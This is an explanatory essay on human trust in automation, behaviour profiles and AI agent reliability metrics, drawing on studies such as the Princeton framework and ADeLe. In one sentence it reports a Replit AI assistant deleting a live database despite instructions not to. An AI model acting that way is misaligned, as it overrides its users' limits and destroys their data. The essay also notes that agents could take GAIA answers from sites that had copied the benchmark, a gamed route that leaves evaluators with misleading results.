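Muir and Moray found a high correlation between trust and use, but Ranes and colleagues, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, found none. They asked 17 Army aviators to do four tasks at once on a simulator, including tracking a target and managing resources. The aviators could switch on automation for any task at any time, or accept it when a drop in their performance triggered a prompt. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90 per cent in the other two.

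Aviators who were more willing to trust automation in general rated the system they used higher on the Jian questionnaire after each trial. But neither measure predicted how much they used the system, and they used it about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent reliable. Use depended more on the task and the workload. Aviators handed over tracking and resource management more often than communications or system monitoring, and they were more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier.

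Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone can't predict how aviators will use automation. With only 17 people, though, the study could easily have missed a real but moderate link between trust and use. Equal use at the two levels of reliability also doesn't prove that the aviators ignored reliability. A calibrated operator changes her behaviour only when a change in reliability makes another choice better. The aviators scored higher the more they used the automation, so switching it on may have been the right choice even at 70 per cent reliability.

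Balfe and colleagues observed 21 experienced British railway signallers at work. The signallers supervise a system that sets train routes automatically, but they can step in and set a route themselves, which is a mild form of disuse. An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, and the signallers then rated 19 statements about the system.

Signallers who stepped in least were more likely to agree that they trusted the system. They also said they understood it better, and understanding was the dimension of trust on which they differed most clearly from the others. Time spent monitoring was unrelated to trust. Balfe and colleagues suggest that when every machine in a control room is highly reliable, reliability explains little of the difference between operators.

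Their statistics call for some caution. They compared 8 signallers who rarely stepped in with 5 who often did, and made the same kind of comparison for monitoring and for time spent on other things. With 19 statements and three groupings, about three of the 57 comparisons would reach the usual significance threshold by chance, and nine reached it. One signaller stepped in far more on one day than on another, though he was at the same workstation and reported smooth running both times. His trust in a system he had used for at least five years is unlikely to have changed that much.

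The link between trust and use seems strongest when operators can choose freely and have little else to think about, as in the milk plant. It weakens when workload, habit or the type of task determines whether they use the machine. A manager can probably find out whether staff will use a machine by watching them work with it, but will have to ask them to learn why they don't.

Data collected by Mezzacappa and colleagues could provide a better test. In a virtual battlefield, they recorded 26 soldiers' performance, reliance and answers about trust. During live exercises, 11 members of a platoon answered questions before training, after training and after each of two sets of missions. Some soldiers saw real equipment fail, including an armed four-legged robot with which only four of six soldiers could complete a round of practice. The researchers were still processing the data in 2025.

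### Do well-calibrated users perform better?

The usual argument for calibration depends on the assumption that people do better with a machine when their trust matches its reliability. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, tested this with students who screened X-ray images using an automated aid. They measured calibration in three ways: how accurately a student perceived the aid's reliability, how closely that perception followed changes in the aid's actual reliability over time, and how closely the student's trust followed those changes.

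Only the first measure was related to how well students performed and how many of the aid's failures they caught, and the benefit was small. Together, the three measures accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in performance between students.

A small effect is unsurprising because a student who knows how often the aid is right still doesn't know which images it got wrong. For the other two measures, the problem may be what earns a good score. A student could follow every rise and fall in the aid's reliability and still be 20 points too high throughout.

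Given Merritt and colleagues' result, trainers and designers can't assume that improving people's calibration will also improve their performance, though the result doesn't show that calibration is useless.

### Why experience can't calibrate trust in a very reliable machine

Yang and colleagues' participants saw plenty of failures, between 4 and 12 in 40 trials. Operators of good machines see very few. Suppose a machine fails once in every 1,000 uses on average, at random, and an operator uses it 200 times. The chance that she sees no failure is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, or

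0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If a machine fails on average once in 1,000 uses, an operator who has used it 200 times has an 82 per cent chance of having seen no failures, a 16 per cent chance of having seen exactly one and a 2 per cent chance of having seen more. If she judges only by what she has seen, she will conclude either that the machine never fails or that it fails at least once in 200 uses, which is at least five times the true rate. She can't arrive at the true rate, because it corresponds to 0.2 failures in 200 uses and she can only see a whole number.

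An operator who has used a machine 200 times without a failure has some reason to think that it fails less than once in 100 uses, because a machine that failed that often would have only a 13 per cent chance of such a record. But the record does little to help her tell a machine that fails once in 1,000 uses from one that fails once in 10,000, since their chances of getting through 200 uses without a failure are 82 and 98 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no worse than one in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 uses without a failure.

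Using a machine 200 times gives an operator almost no help in telling whether it errs once in 1,000 uses or once in 10,000, but the difference can determine whether she should check its output. If an uncaught error costs 2,000 times as much as a check, and a check always finds the error, she should check every output at the higher error rate and none at the lower.

Seeing a failure doesn't calibrate an operator's trust either. If her trust changed at the rate that Yang and colleagues' averages imply, one failure would lower it from almost 100 to about 94, the right level for a machine that fails once in 17 uses. After about 30 successes, it would be back above 99. Her trust would be far too low for a short time, and for most of the remaining time she would act as though the machine never failed.

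These figures assume that the operator notices every failure. If she notices only half, her chance of seeing no failures in 200 uses rises to 90 per cent. Yang and colleagues told participants after each trial whether they were right, but the Royal Majesty's officers had no such feedback for 34 hours.

Experience teaches an operator even less about which conditions make a machine fail. Suppose the machine fails once in every 50 uses in heavy rain and never otherwise, and 5 per cent of uses are in heavy rain. Its overall failure rate is still one in 1,000. In 200 uses, an operator will have used it in heavy rain about ten times and most likely seen it work every time. Her experience then gives her no reason to trust it less in heavy rain, even though it fails there at 20 times its average rate.

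Operators also seem slow to notice when a good machine gets worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a 2026 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which 60 people worked with aids that began at 75 or 90 per cent reliability. Some aids then lost 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. After 80 or 100 trials, it took a larger loss for half of the participants to report a problem if the aid had started at 90 per cent rather than 75.

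Careful counting would produce the opposite result. Over 100 trials, a 10-point drop in reliability raises the expected number of errors from 10 to 20 for the better aid and from 25 to 35 for the worse one, and the first change is easier to distinguish from bad luck. Participants may have been reacting to the number of errors they saw instead of to a change in that number. If so, a good machine has to get much worse before people react.

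Operators who pool their experience can estimate a failure rate that none of them could estimate alone. If a machine fails about once in 1,000 uses and 1,000 operators each use it 200 times, they will see about 200 failures between them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15 per cent. But somebody has to collect the reports, because about 820 of those operators will never have seen the machine fail.

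## What should a behaviour profile contain?

A behaviour profile summarises how often a machine succeeds in different operating conditions, how it fails and how certain those figures are. Operators can use it to learn about failures too rare for them to have seen. Profiles have no standard form. Some break down a machine's record by surroundings or task, and others by properties of the machine, such as whether it behaves consistently.

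### Why one success rate is not enough

Suppose a driverless airport shuttle has a detector that decides whether to stop for something ahead. Its decisions are right 99 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent of the time in fog. If it makes 10 per cent of its decisions in fog, its overall success rate is

0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 60 = 95.1 per cent.

The same detector scores 79.5 per cent at an airport where it makes half its decisions in fog. A brochure that truthfully gave the detector's accuracy at the first airport as 95 per cent would badly mislead a buyer at the foggy one.

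An overall rate also doesn't show which decisions are worth checking. Suppose a rival detector is right 95 per cent of the time in any weather, so the two score about the same at the clearer airport. A check costs 1 and always finds the error, and an uncaught error costs 10, so checking is worthwhile when reliability is below 90 per cent. With the fog-sensitive detector, a supervisor should check every decision in fog and none in clear weather. Over 100 decisions, the checks cost 10 and the expected 0.9 uncaught errors cost 9, for a total of 19. With the rival, which is always above 90 per cent, she checks nothing and expects five errors, which cost 50. The fog-sensitive detector therefore has the lower total cost, but only if the supervisor knows it is less reliable in fog.

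### Choosing the conditions

Carmakers specify the conditions in which an automated driving system should work, such as particular roads, speeds and weather, and call them its operational design domain. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) summarises the industry's scale of driving automation. At levels 3 and 4 the car is in control only in limited conditions, and only a level 5 car can drive safely in all conditions.

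A design domain describes the conditions in which the maker intends the system to work. A profile adds measured results, ideally from just outside that domain as well as inside it, because an operator may not notice when the machine leaves it. A useful profile of the Royal Majesty's autopilot, for example, would have included results for dead reckoning. NASA's engineers test hardware at the extremes of the environment they expect it to meet, partly to find out how much margin it has.

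Hobbs and colleagues point out that this is harder for machines that make their own decisions, because they have to behave well in a wide and often poorly defined range of circumstances. Spacecraft are an extreme case because nobody can fully reproduce space on the ground, and a mistake in orbit can cause a collision whose debris causes others. Some rows of a spacecraft's profile will therefore rest on simulation or stay empty, and the profile should show which ones.

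### How many trials does each condition need?

Suppose the shuttle's detector gets through 300 trials in clear weather without missing an obstacle. A detector that misses 1 per cent of obstacles would do the same with probability

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, at the 95 per cent confidence level researchers normally use. After a perfect score in 300 trials, it could therefore be about 1 per cent. If the shuttle meets 200 obstacles a day, that would mean about two misses a day.

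The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers collected all 300 on ten mornings, and whatever makes the detector fail lasts a whole morning, they have something closer to ten trials. Ten mornings without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent.

Each added condition multiplies the number of trials needed. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light, three speeds and five kinds of object make 180 combinations. At 300 trials each, that's 54,000 trials, and distinguishing wet roads from dry doubles it. A team that can run only 1,000 trials and spreads them evenly will have five or six per combination. Even a perfect score in six trials is consistent with a failure rate of about 40 per cent.

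Testers can merge cells whose results look alike, or spend most of their trials where a failure would do most harm. They can also use a statistical model to estimate a cell from its neighbours, but this assumes that the effects of different conditions combine predictably. A machine may perform much worse in fog at night than its separate results for fog and for darkness suggest. Whichever method they choose, the profile should give the number of trials behind each figure, so that readers can tell whether a figure such as 99 per cent is well supported.

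### Kinds of failure, severity and warning signs

A finished profile of the shuttle's detector might look like this if testers ran 300 trials with an obstacle and 300 without one in each kind of weather. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 594 of 600 (99%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
| Missed obstacles | 0 of 300 (0–1%) | 60 of 300 (16–25%) |
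| Needless stops | 6 of 300 (1–4%) | 180 of 300 (54–66%) |
| Worst result | Passengers jolted | Hit a dummy at 15 km/h |
| Warning sign | None found | Low-contrast light on before 54 of the 60 misses |
| Version and date | 4.1, March 2026 | 4.1, March 2026 |

Three quarters of the mistakes in fog are needless stops, which annoy passengers. The other quarter are misses, which could kill someone, and the figure of 60 per cent doesn't show this difference. That figure also depends on the base rate, as the reliability of an alarm does, and would fall to about 40 per cent if only one decision in 100 involved a real obstacle. The rates for misses and needless stops would not change, so a buyer at another airport can use those instead.

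The warning light came on before nine in ten misses, which suggests it is useful, but the testers should also report how often it comes on when the detector is right. If it stays on throughout every fog, operators could learn as much by looking out of the window.

A behaviour profile should report the probability and severity of each failure separately. Military safety engineers combine the two in a matrix, which Hobbs and colleagues reproduce. In this matrix, a catastrophic failure is a high risk if it is frequent, a serious risk if it is remote and a medium risk if it is improbable. A negligible failure that happens frequently is also a medium risk. A profile that reported only the risk level would therefore give the same rating to a machine that constantly makes trivial mistakes and one that might, very rarely, destroy itself, even though the first machine's operator can ignore most failures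 and the second's needs an emergency plan.

### Version, date and judge

NASA qualifies a spacecraft design once, however many units it builds, as long as the design doesn't change. Software that its maker updates every few weeks can't stay qualified this way. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 scored interviews by an AI agent that interviews people by voice and video. The agent's reliability rose by about half a standard deviation between March and August 2026, and it changed materially from one logged release to the next. A reliability figure from March would therefore have been out of date by August.

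Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's whole improvement over five months. A change in the mix of reviewers hid some of that improvement until Zhang and Esposito corrected for it. Where success is a matter of judgement, a profile needs to record who judged it, and a company that changes its judges should have the old and new judges score some of the same cases.

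### The Princeton framework for AI agents

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The conditions a shuttle will meet are fairly easy to list, but an AI agent may encounter any web page, software tool or instruction. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents. Nobody has settled what counts as a failure when an agent gets the right result by an unsafe route, or which mix of tasks to test.

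The Princeton researchers instead broke agents' behaviour down by four properties that recur in the safety standards of fields such as aviation, nuclear power and rail. They measured these with 12 scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | What it covers | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task turn out alike | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
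| Robustness | Whether success survives faults and superficial changes | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence shows when the agent will fail | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance, harm severity |

**Consistency.** If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

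(2p − 1)².

The overall consistency score is the average across tasks. With five attempts at a task, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score is meant to measure consistency separately from ability. Two agents might each succeed 60 per cent of the time. If one always succeeds at the same 60 tasks in 100, it scores 1, and its owner can give it only those tasks. If the other succeeds in three of five attempts at every task, it scores 0.04, and its owner can't predict which attempts will succeed.

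Five attempts can make an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 because its five results will sometimes agree by luck. The score describes the observed attempts, so two agents' scores are comparable only if they made the same number of attempts.

An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task on which an agent's results were not unanimous. Four outside readers spotted the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the project's results. The project's *Methodology* page still gives the old formula. Scores from before and after the correction are not comparable, so a profile needs a version number for its measurements as well as for the machine.

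**Robustness.** Each robustness score is a ratio,

accuracy under the changed conditions ÷ ordinary accuracy,

with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent when somebody rewords the instructions scores 0.75, and so does one that falls from 20 to 15. The rewordings imitate real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The format changes are things like a date or a field name in a different style. For the tool faults, the researchers made one call in five to an outside tool go wrong, most often with a timeout or a server error.

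**Predictability.** After each task the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They sorted the answers into ten bands and calculated

calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |a − c|,

where n is the number of tasks in a band, N is the total, a is the share of the band's tasks that succeeded and c is the average confidence in the band. The sum is the average gap between confidence and success, which computer scientists call expected calibration error. Discrimination is the share of pairs, each made up of one success and one failure, in which the agent was more confident about the success. Ties count as half, so an agent whose confidence carries no information scores 0.5. The Brier score rewards both qualities at once:

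Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²,

where c is the confidence in one task and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose three agents each attempt the same 100 tasks, and each succeeds at 45 of the 50 easy ones and 25 of the 50 hard ones.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 90% on easy tasks, 50% on hard ones | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
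| 100% on easy tasks, 80% on hard ones | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The agent that gives 70 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a supervisor choose what to check, like the fence camera that displayed "84% sure" beside every label. The overconfident agent in the last row has the lowest Brier score, yet a supervisor who knows how it behaves could catch 25 of its 30 failures by checking the half of the tasks it is less sure of. If she chose by Brier score alone, she would pick the wrong agent.

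**Safety.** A language model reads the record of each task and judges whether the agent broke a rule, for example by refunding the wrong amount. Each task with a violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, based on its worst violation. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average weight of the tasks with violations.

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, with the Brier score used for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 per cent would look excellent in an average. They treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. Their reason is sound, but the safety score has the same problem. That agent would score 0.99 on safety, the same as one that commits a minor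 violation in 4 per cent of tasks. A reader has to look at compliance and harm severity separately to tell the two agents apart.

### What the tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. Each agent attempted every task five times.

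Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable than their predecessors. On the tracker's leaderboard, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

Accuracy and reliability are less separate than the paper's framing suggests. Across the 15 rows of the leaderboard, they correlate at about 0.92. About three quarters of the gap in reliability between the top and bottom agents comes from the Brier score, which depends on accuracy. An agent that always gives its average success rate as its confidence will score 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.84 if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Robustness was already close to its maximum for many agents. The claim that reliability lags accuracy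 therefore partly reflects the scales used to measure them.

The separate scores are more informative than the average. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard succeeded at 80 per cent of its tasks, but its discrimination score of 0.54 tied for the lowest, so its confidence barely indicated which tasks it had failed. Two agents that were both about 28 per cent accurate had calibration scores of 0.56 and 0.43. The least accurate agent had one of the highest scores for outcome consistency, mostly, it seems, because it failed regularly.

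Agents tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem. Recent models were much better calibrated. Discrimination improved in newer models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and even on τ-bench most models' confidence was no better than chance for deciding which answers to accept. Rule-breaking became rarer, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

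Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats but varied a good deal when the researchers reworded the instructions. The result for faults may be weaker evidence than it looks, because in the paper's pseudocode the testing software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of recovery. If the experiment ran that way, only about one fault in ten persisted, and agents saw a failure in about 2 per cent of their calls.

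### Limits of the Princeton tests

Flaws in a benchmark can distort a profile. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Agents' calibration scores improved on these tasks, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. The team also found three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including looking them up on websites that had copied the benchmark. They closed all three and tested again.

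Twenty-six tasks are too few to say much about rare disasters. If an agent attempts each task five times and never breaks a rule, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent, assuming the 130 attempts are independent. If repeat attempts at the same task add little information, the rate could be as high as 11 per cent.

Rabanser and colleagues list other limits. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. They tested each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and another scaffold could produce a different profile. A language model judged the safety violations, and it makes mistakes. They turned off the deliberate randomness in models' output where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in use. They didn't test how agents handle deliberate attacks.

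They argue that their scores could have given early warning of real failures, such as when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. But they matched the scores to incidents that had already happened, and they report no tests of the products involved.

Whether a low score matters depends on the job. A person who wants ideas for a party doesn't need the same list each time, so low consistency is fine there. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who reviews its work but dangerous if it runs unattended. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, keeps the four dimensions and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

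*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by other researchers, applies the framework to CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, after agents' accuracy became too high to tell them apart. It also sorts 56 remaining failures by cause. Agents with one scaffold tended to report the wrong measure, while those with another tended to run out of time or fail to install the software they needed. An operator would check for these problems in different ways, so the causes may be more useful to her than the scores.

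### A profile by type of task

The Princeton scores describe what an agent is like but are little help in deciding which jobs to give it. OpenAI has published figures that help with this in *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the coding agents its own researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the period as 1 August to 18 October. The table adds figures from two other news reports, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

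| Type of work | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

The broad categories of communication, analysis and research infrastructure may include some of the narrower tasks. OpenAI also divides tasks by length. In October, agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. A researcher who knew only the 46 per cent figure would trust an agent too little with watching a training run and too much with writing serving code.

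These rates come from real work, which is an advantage over a benchmark, but the researchers chose what to delegate. If they gave agents only the serving code that looked easy, the rate for all such code would be lower than 25 per cent. Their choices also affect comparisons over time. The rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was 23 per cent in March, and OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may be due to a change in what researchers assigned. Whatever the cause, a profile from March would be a poor guide by October.

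OpenAI had described its methods in a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded the cases with an uncertain outcome. If 60 tasks in 100 succeeded, 20 failed and 20 were uncertain, the published rate would be 75 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent. The definition of success matters even more. In the same report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A profile that counted those tasks as successes would show more than twice the success rate of one that didn't. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two reports may not match.

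### Are system cards behaviour profiles?

AI developers publish a system card, or model card, with most major models. It typically names the model and its release date, reports scores on capability benchmarks, and describes safety tests, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. That covers some of what a profile needs, and the better cards also describe particular kinds of failure in detail.

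Cards fall short mainly in how they break down results. They rarely show a hospital or an airline how often a model will mishandle its own kind of task with its own data. Rabanser and colleagues write that benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from a single run in a fixed environment, which does not show whether the agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow. They add that safety tests have mostly concerned harmful requests and flattery, rather than the damage a model can do when it fails at a legitimate job. For example, a customer-service agent that refuses to help with a crime may still refund the wrong amount.

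A card also describes a model on its own, but an operator uses the model inside a scaffold with particular tools and permissions. The kinds of failure on CORE-Bench varied with the scaffold, so even a perfect card could not serve as the profile of a customer's agent. The organisation that deploys the agent has to test it in its own setting, using the card as a starting point.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a form of behaviour profile for banks and similar institutions. Each profile makes a limited claim that evidence could refute, meets minimum standards and lists the changes that would invalidate it. An institution can begin with its own assertions about an agent, test them in the setting where the agent works, then have an independent party verify them. The paper leaves compiling profiles for real deployments as the next step.

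## Does a profile hold in conditions that were not tested?

A behaviour profile gives evidence about the tested conditions, and anyone who uses it in other conditions has to make an assumption about how they compare with the tested ones. The airport shuttle's detector is right 99 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent in fog, but the testers never tried it in snow. If snow affects the detector as fog does, the supervisor should check every decision on a snowy morning, but if snow makes no difference, she needn't check any. More trials in fog and clear weather wouldn't show which is true.

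People tend to guess at untested abilities by analogy with human ability, which works fairly well when they are judging other people. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) points out that employers can assume adult applicants share basic perception, reasoning and communication, and need to test only what distinguishes them. AI systems have no such common foundation, so one that knows more facts than any person may fail at something most adults find easy. An organisation can test only some of the tasks a system will face, so the system will very probably meet combinations of demands that nobody tested.

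### How people generalise from one AI answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

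Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would. The program estimated that people had a 46 per cent chance of changing their minds after a wrong answer and a 32 per cent chance after a right one. If a model got a basic question about colour wrong, people were likely to change their minds about whether it could answer a hard chemistry question, but a right answer made little difference. That would be sensible if the model were a person, since someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one.

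Language models did not follow this pattern. Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question. It also worked out which position a player held after some swaps in a football team, then got a nearly identical puzzle wrong.

A more capable machine can be worse to rely on. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user tries both and concludes that the first can do arithmetic and the second can do mathematics in general. She then uses the first only for arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. If she gives the second equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

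In one study, researchers scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored highest when users would rely on a model they thought more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and lowest when they required 99 per cent. This suggests that larger models give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The second result is weaker than it sounds. At the 99 per cent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the much smaller Alpaca scored best, at 0.392, so people gave both models a little over a 60 per cent chance of correctly answering questions they went on to fail. The researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs, and a gap that small may be due to chance. They also used the program's predictions of people's beliefs, and respondents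 were never told a model's name, so they couldn't take GPT-4's reputation into account. The finding that people were too optimistic about all eight models is better supported.

Those models are long out of date, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's habits to change with experience. Other work from the period, reviewed by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, found that people predicted GPT-4's successes only marginally better than chance, and that their predictions became less reliable as systems became more capable. Zhou and colleagues tried to replace this guesswork with measurement.

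### Ability profiles

Their method scores each task on 18 demands, from 0 (the task doesn't need this) to 5 or more. Eleven of the demands are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding what other people think. Five are areas of knowledge. The last two are how unusual the task is and how long it takes. Rating thousands of items by hand would cost too much, so GPT-4o rated them using written rubrics. For each demand, the correlation between its ratings and the consensus of five people was between 0.75 and 0.94.

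The researchers then run an AI system on the rated items and plot its success rate against the level of each demand, using only items on which no other demand is higher. The system's ability on each demand is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

Unlike a percentage score, an ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions in the test. Llama got 62 per cent of the relevant science items right. If somebody repeated the hardest items 500 times, its score would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3.

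Predicting how a system will do on a new task means comparing its abilities with the task's demands. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 facing a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The table below names the four abilities and adds two more tasks.

| | Understanding people | Arithmetic | Reading | Everyday knowledge | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
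| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | |
| Work out the cost of a complicated loan from a one-line question | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Failure |
| Summarise a dense contract | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Probable success |
| Check the sums in a very dense contract | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Doubtful |

The system will probably fail at the loan because its arithmetic is two levels too low, and its excellent reading can't make up for that. A calculator would therefore probably help more than a clearer question.

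The last task is harder to predict. The system has about a 50 per cent chance of getting the reading right and the same chance of getting the arithmetic right. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, it will succeed about a quarter of the time, but if it fails at both on the same contracts, it could succeed nearly half the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore train a separate statistical model for each AI system rather than relying on the simple comparison. The model learns from the system's record how the demands combine.

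### How well the predictions held up

The study tested the method on 15 language models and 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To imitate new conditions, it trained the predictor without certain tasks or whole benchmarks, then tested it on those.

The table shows how well the predictions separated successes from failures, on the same scale as the Princeton discrimination score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The two rival methods predict success from the text of the question.

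| | Demand scores | Averaged word meanings | Language model trained to predict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Demand scores were no better than the best rival on familiar tasks, but they lost less accuracy on new ones. They also stayed fairly well calibrated on new benchmarks, where predicted and actual success differed by about 4 percentage points on average. A manager could use them to estimate how many answers in a new batch would be wrong, but they would be less help in identifying the wrong answers.

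Prediction was weak for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The prediction score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items in the battery. A strong model gets most items right, and its few failures reveal little about its limits. This weakness is serious because reasoning models have since become the norm.

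Some of the method's success may also come from how people write benchmarks. A predictor that used only how unusual an item was, how long it took and how easy it was to guess did fairly well. An employee who asks an AI system to draft a letter doesn't give it four options to choose from, so any accuracy that comes from predicting lucky guesses may not carry over to her work. Even the "new benchmarks" were written questions, so they provide little evidence about robots or agents that work for hours.

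*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's summary, *ADeLe*, puts the method's accuracy on new tasks at about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This is close to the 0.88 that the 2025 paper reported for GPT-4o, but that figure measured separation rather than accuracy and came from familiar tasks. If the 88 per cent comes from that figure, the summary overstates how well the method predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks.

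The project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, offers the first version of the battery, whose scales stop at "5 or more". Zhou and colleagues proposed a second set of rubrics for items above that level, which stronger models will need.

Prunty and colleagues applied the approach to workplaces. They profiled six AI systems on a different set of 18 capabilities and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how much each capability mattered in their work. The employees rated importance rather than the level required, so the method can't predict whether a system will pass or fail. Prunty and colleagues recommend it for choosing what to pilot. They also argue that a less capable system whose failures follow a pattern is easier to deploy than a more accurate one whose failures don't, because a person has to review everything the second system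 does.

### When conditions drift

A profile can also go out of date while the machine stays in the same place. Sometimes only the mix of conditions changes, as when fog becomes more common at the airport. The shuttle's figures for fog and for clear weather are still correct, so the supervisor can use them to work out the new overall rate.

A change within one of the conditions is harder to spot. Suppose electric scooters become common at the airport and the detector often misses them. The profile still lists 99 per cent for a clear day, so the supervisor has no reason to look for another row.

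Operators can cause a machine's success rate to drift by changing the tasks they give it. In Vafa and colleagues' framework, the questions a model receives depend on what people believe about it. If a team sees a coding agent fix small bugs and gives it bigger ones, its success rate will fall even though the agent hasn't changed. The rate can also rise if people learn to avoid the agent's weak spots. OpenAI ran into this problem when it tried to compare its agents' success rates between March and October.

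The amount of computing power an AI agent can use is also an operating condition. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, usually caps this amount. In 2026 AISI reported that raising the caps changed how capable the agents seemed and how hard a task they could solve. A customer who gives an agent much less computing power than the testers did is therefore using it outside the tested conditions, even for the same task.

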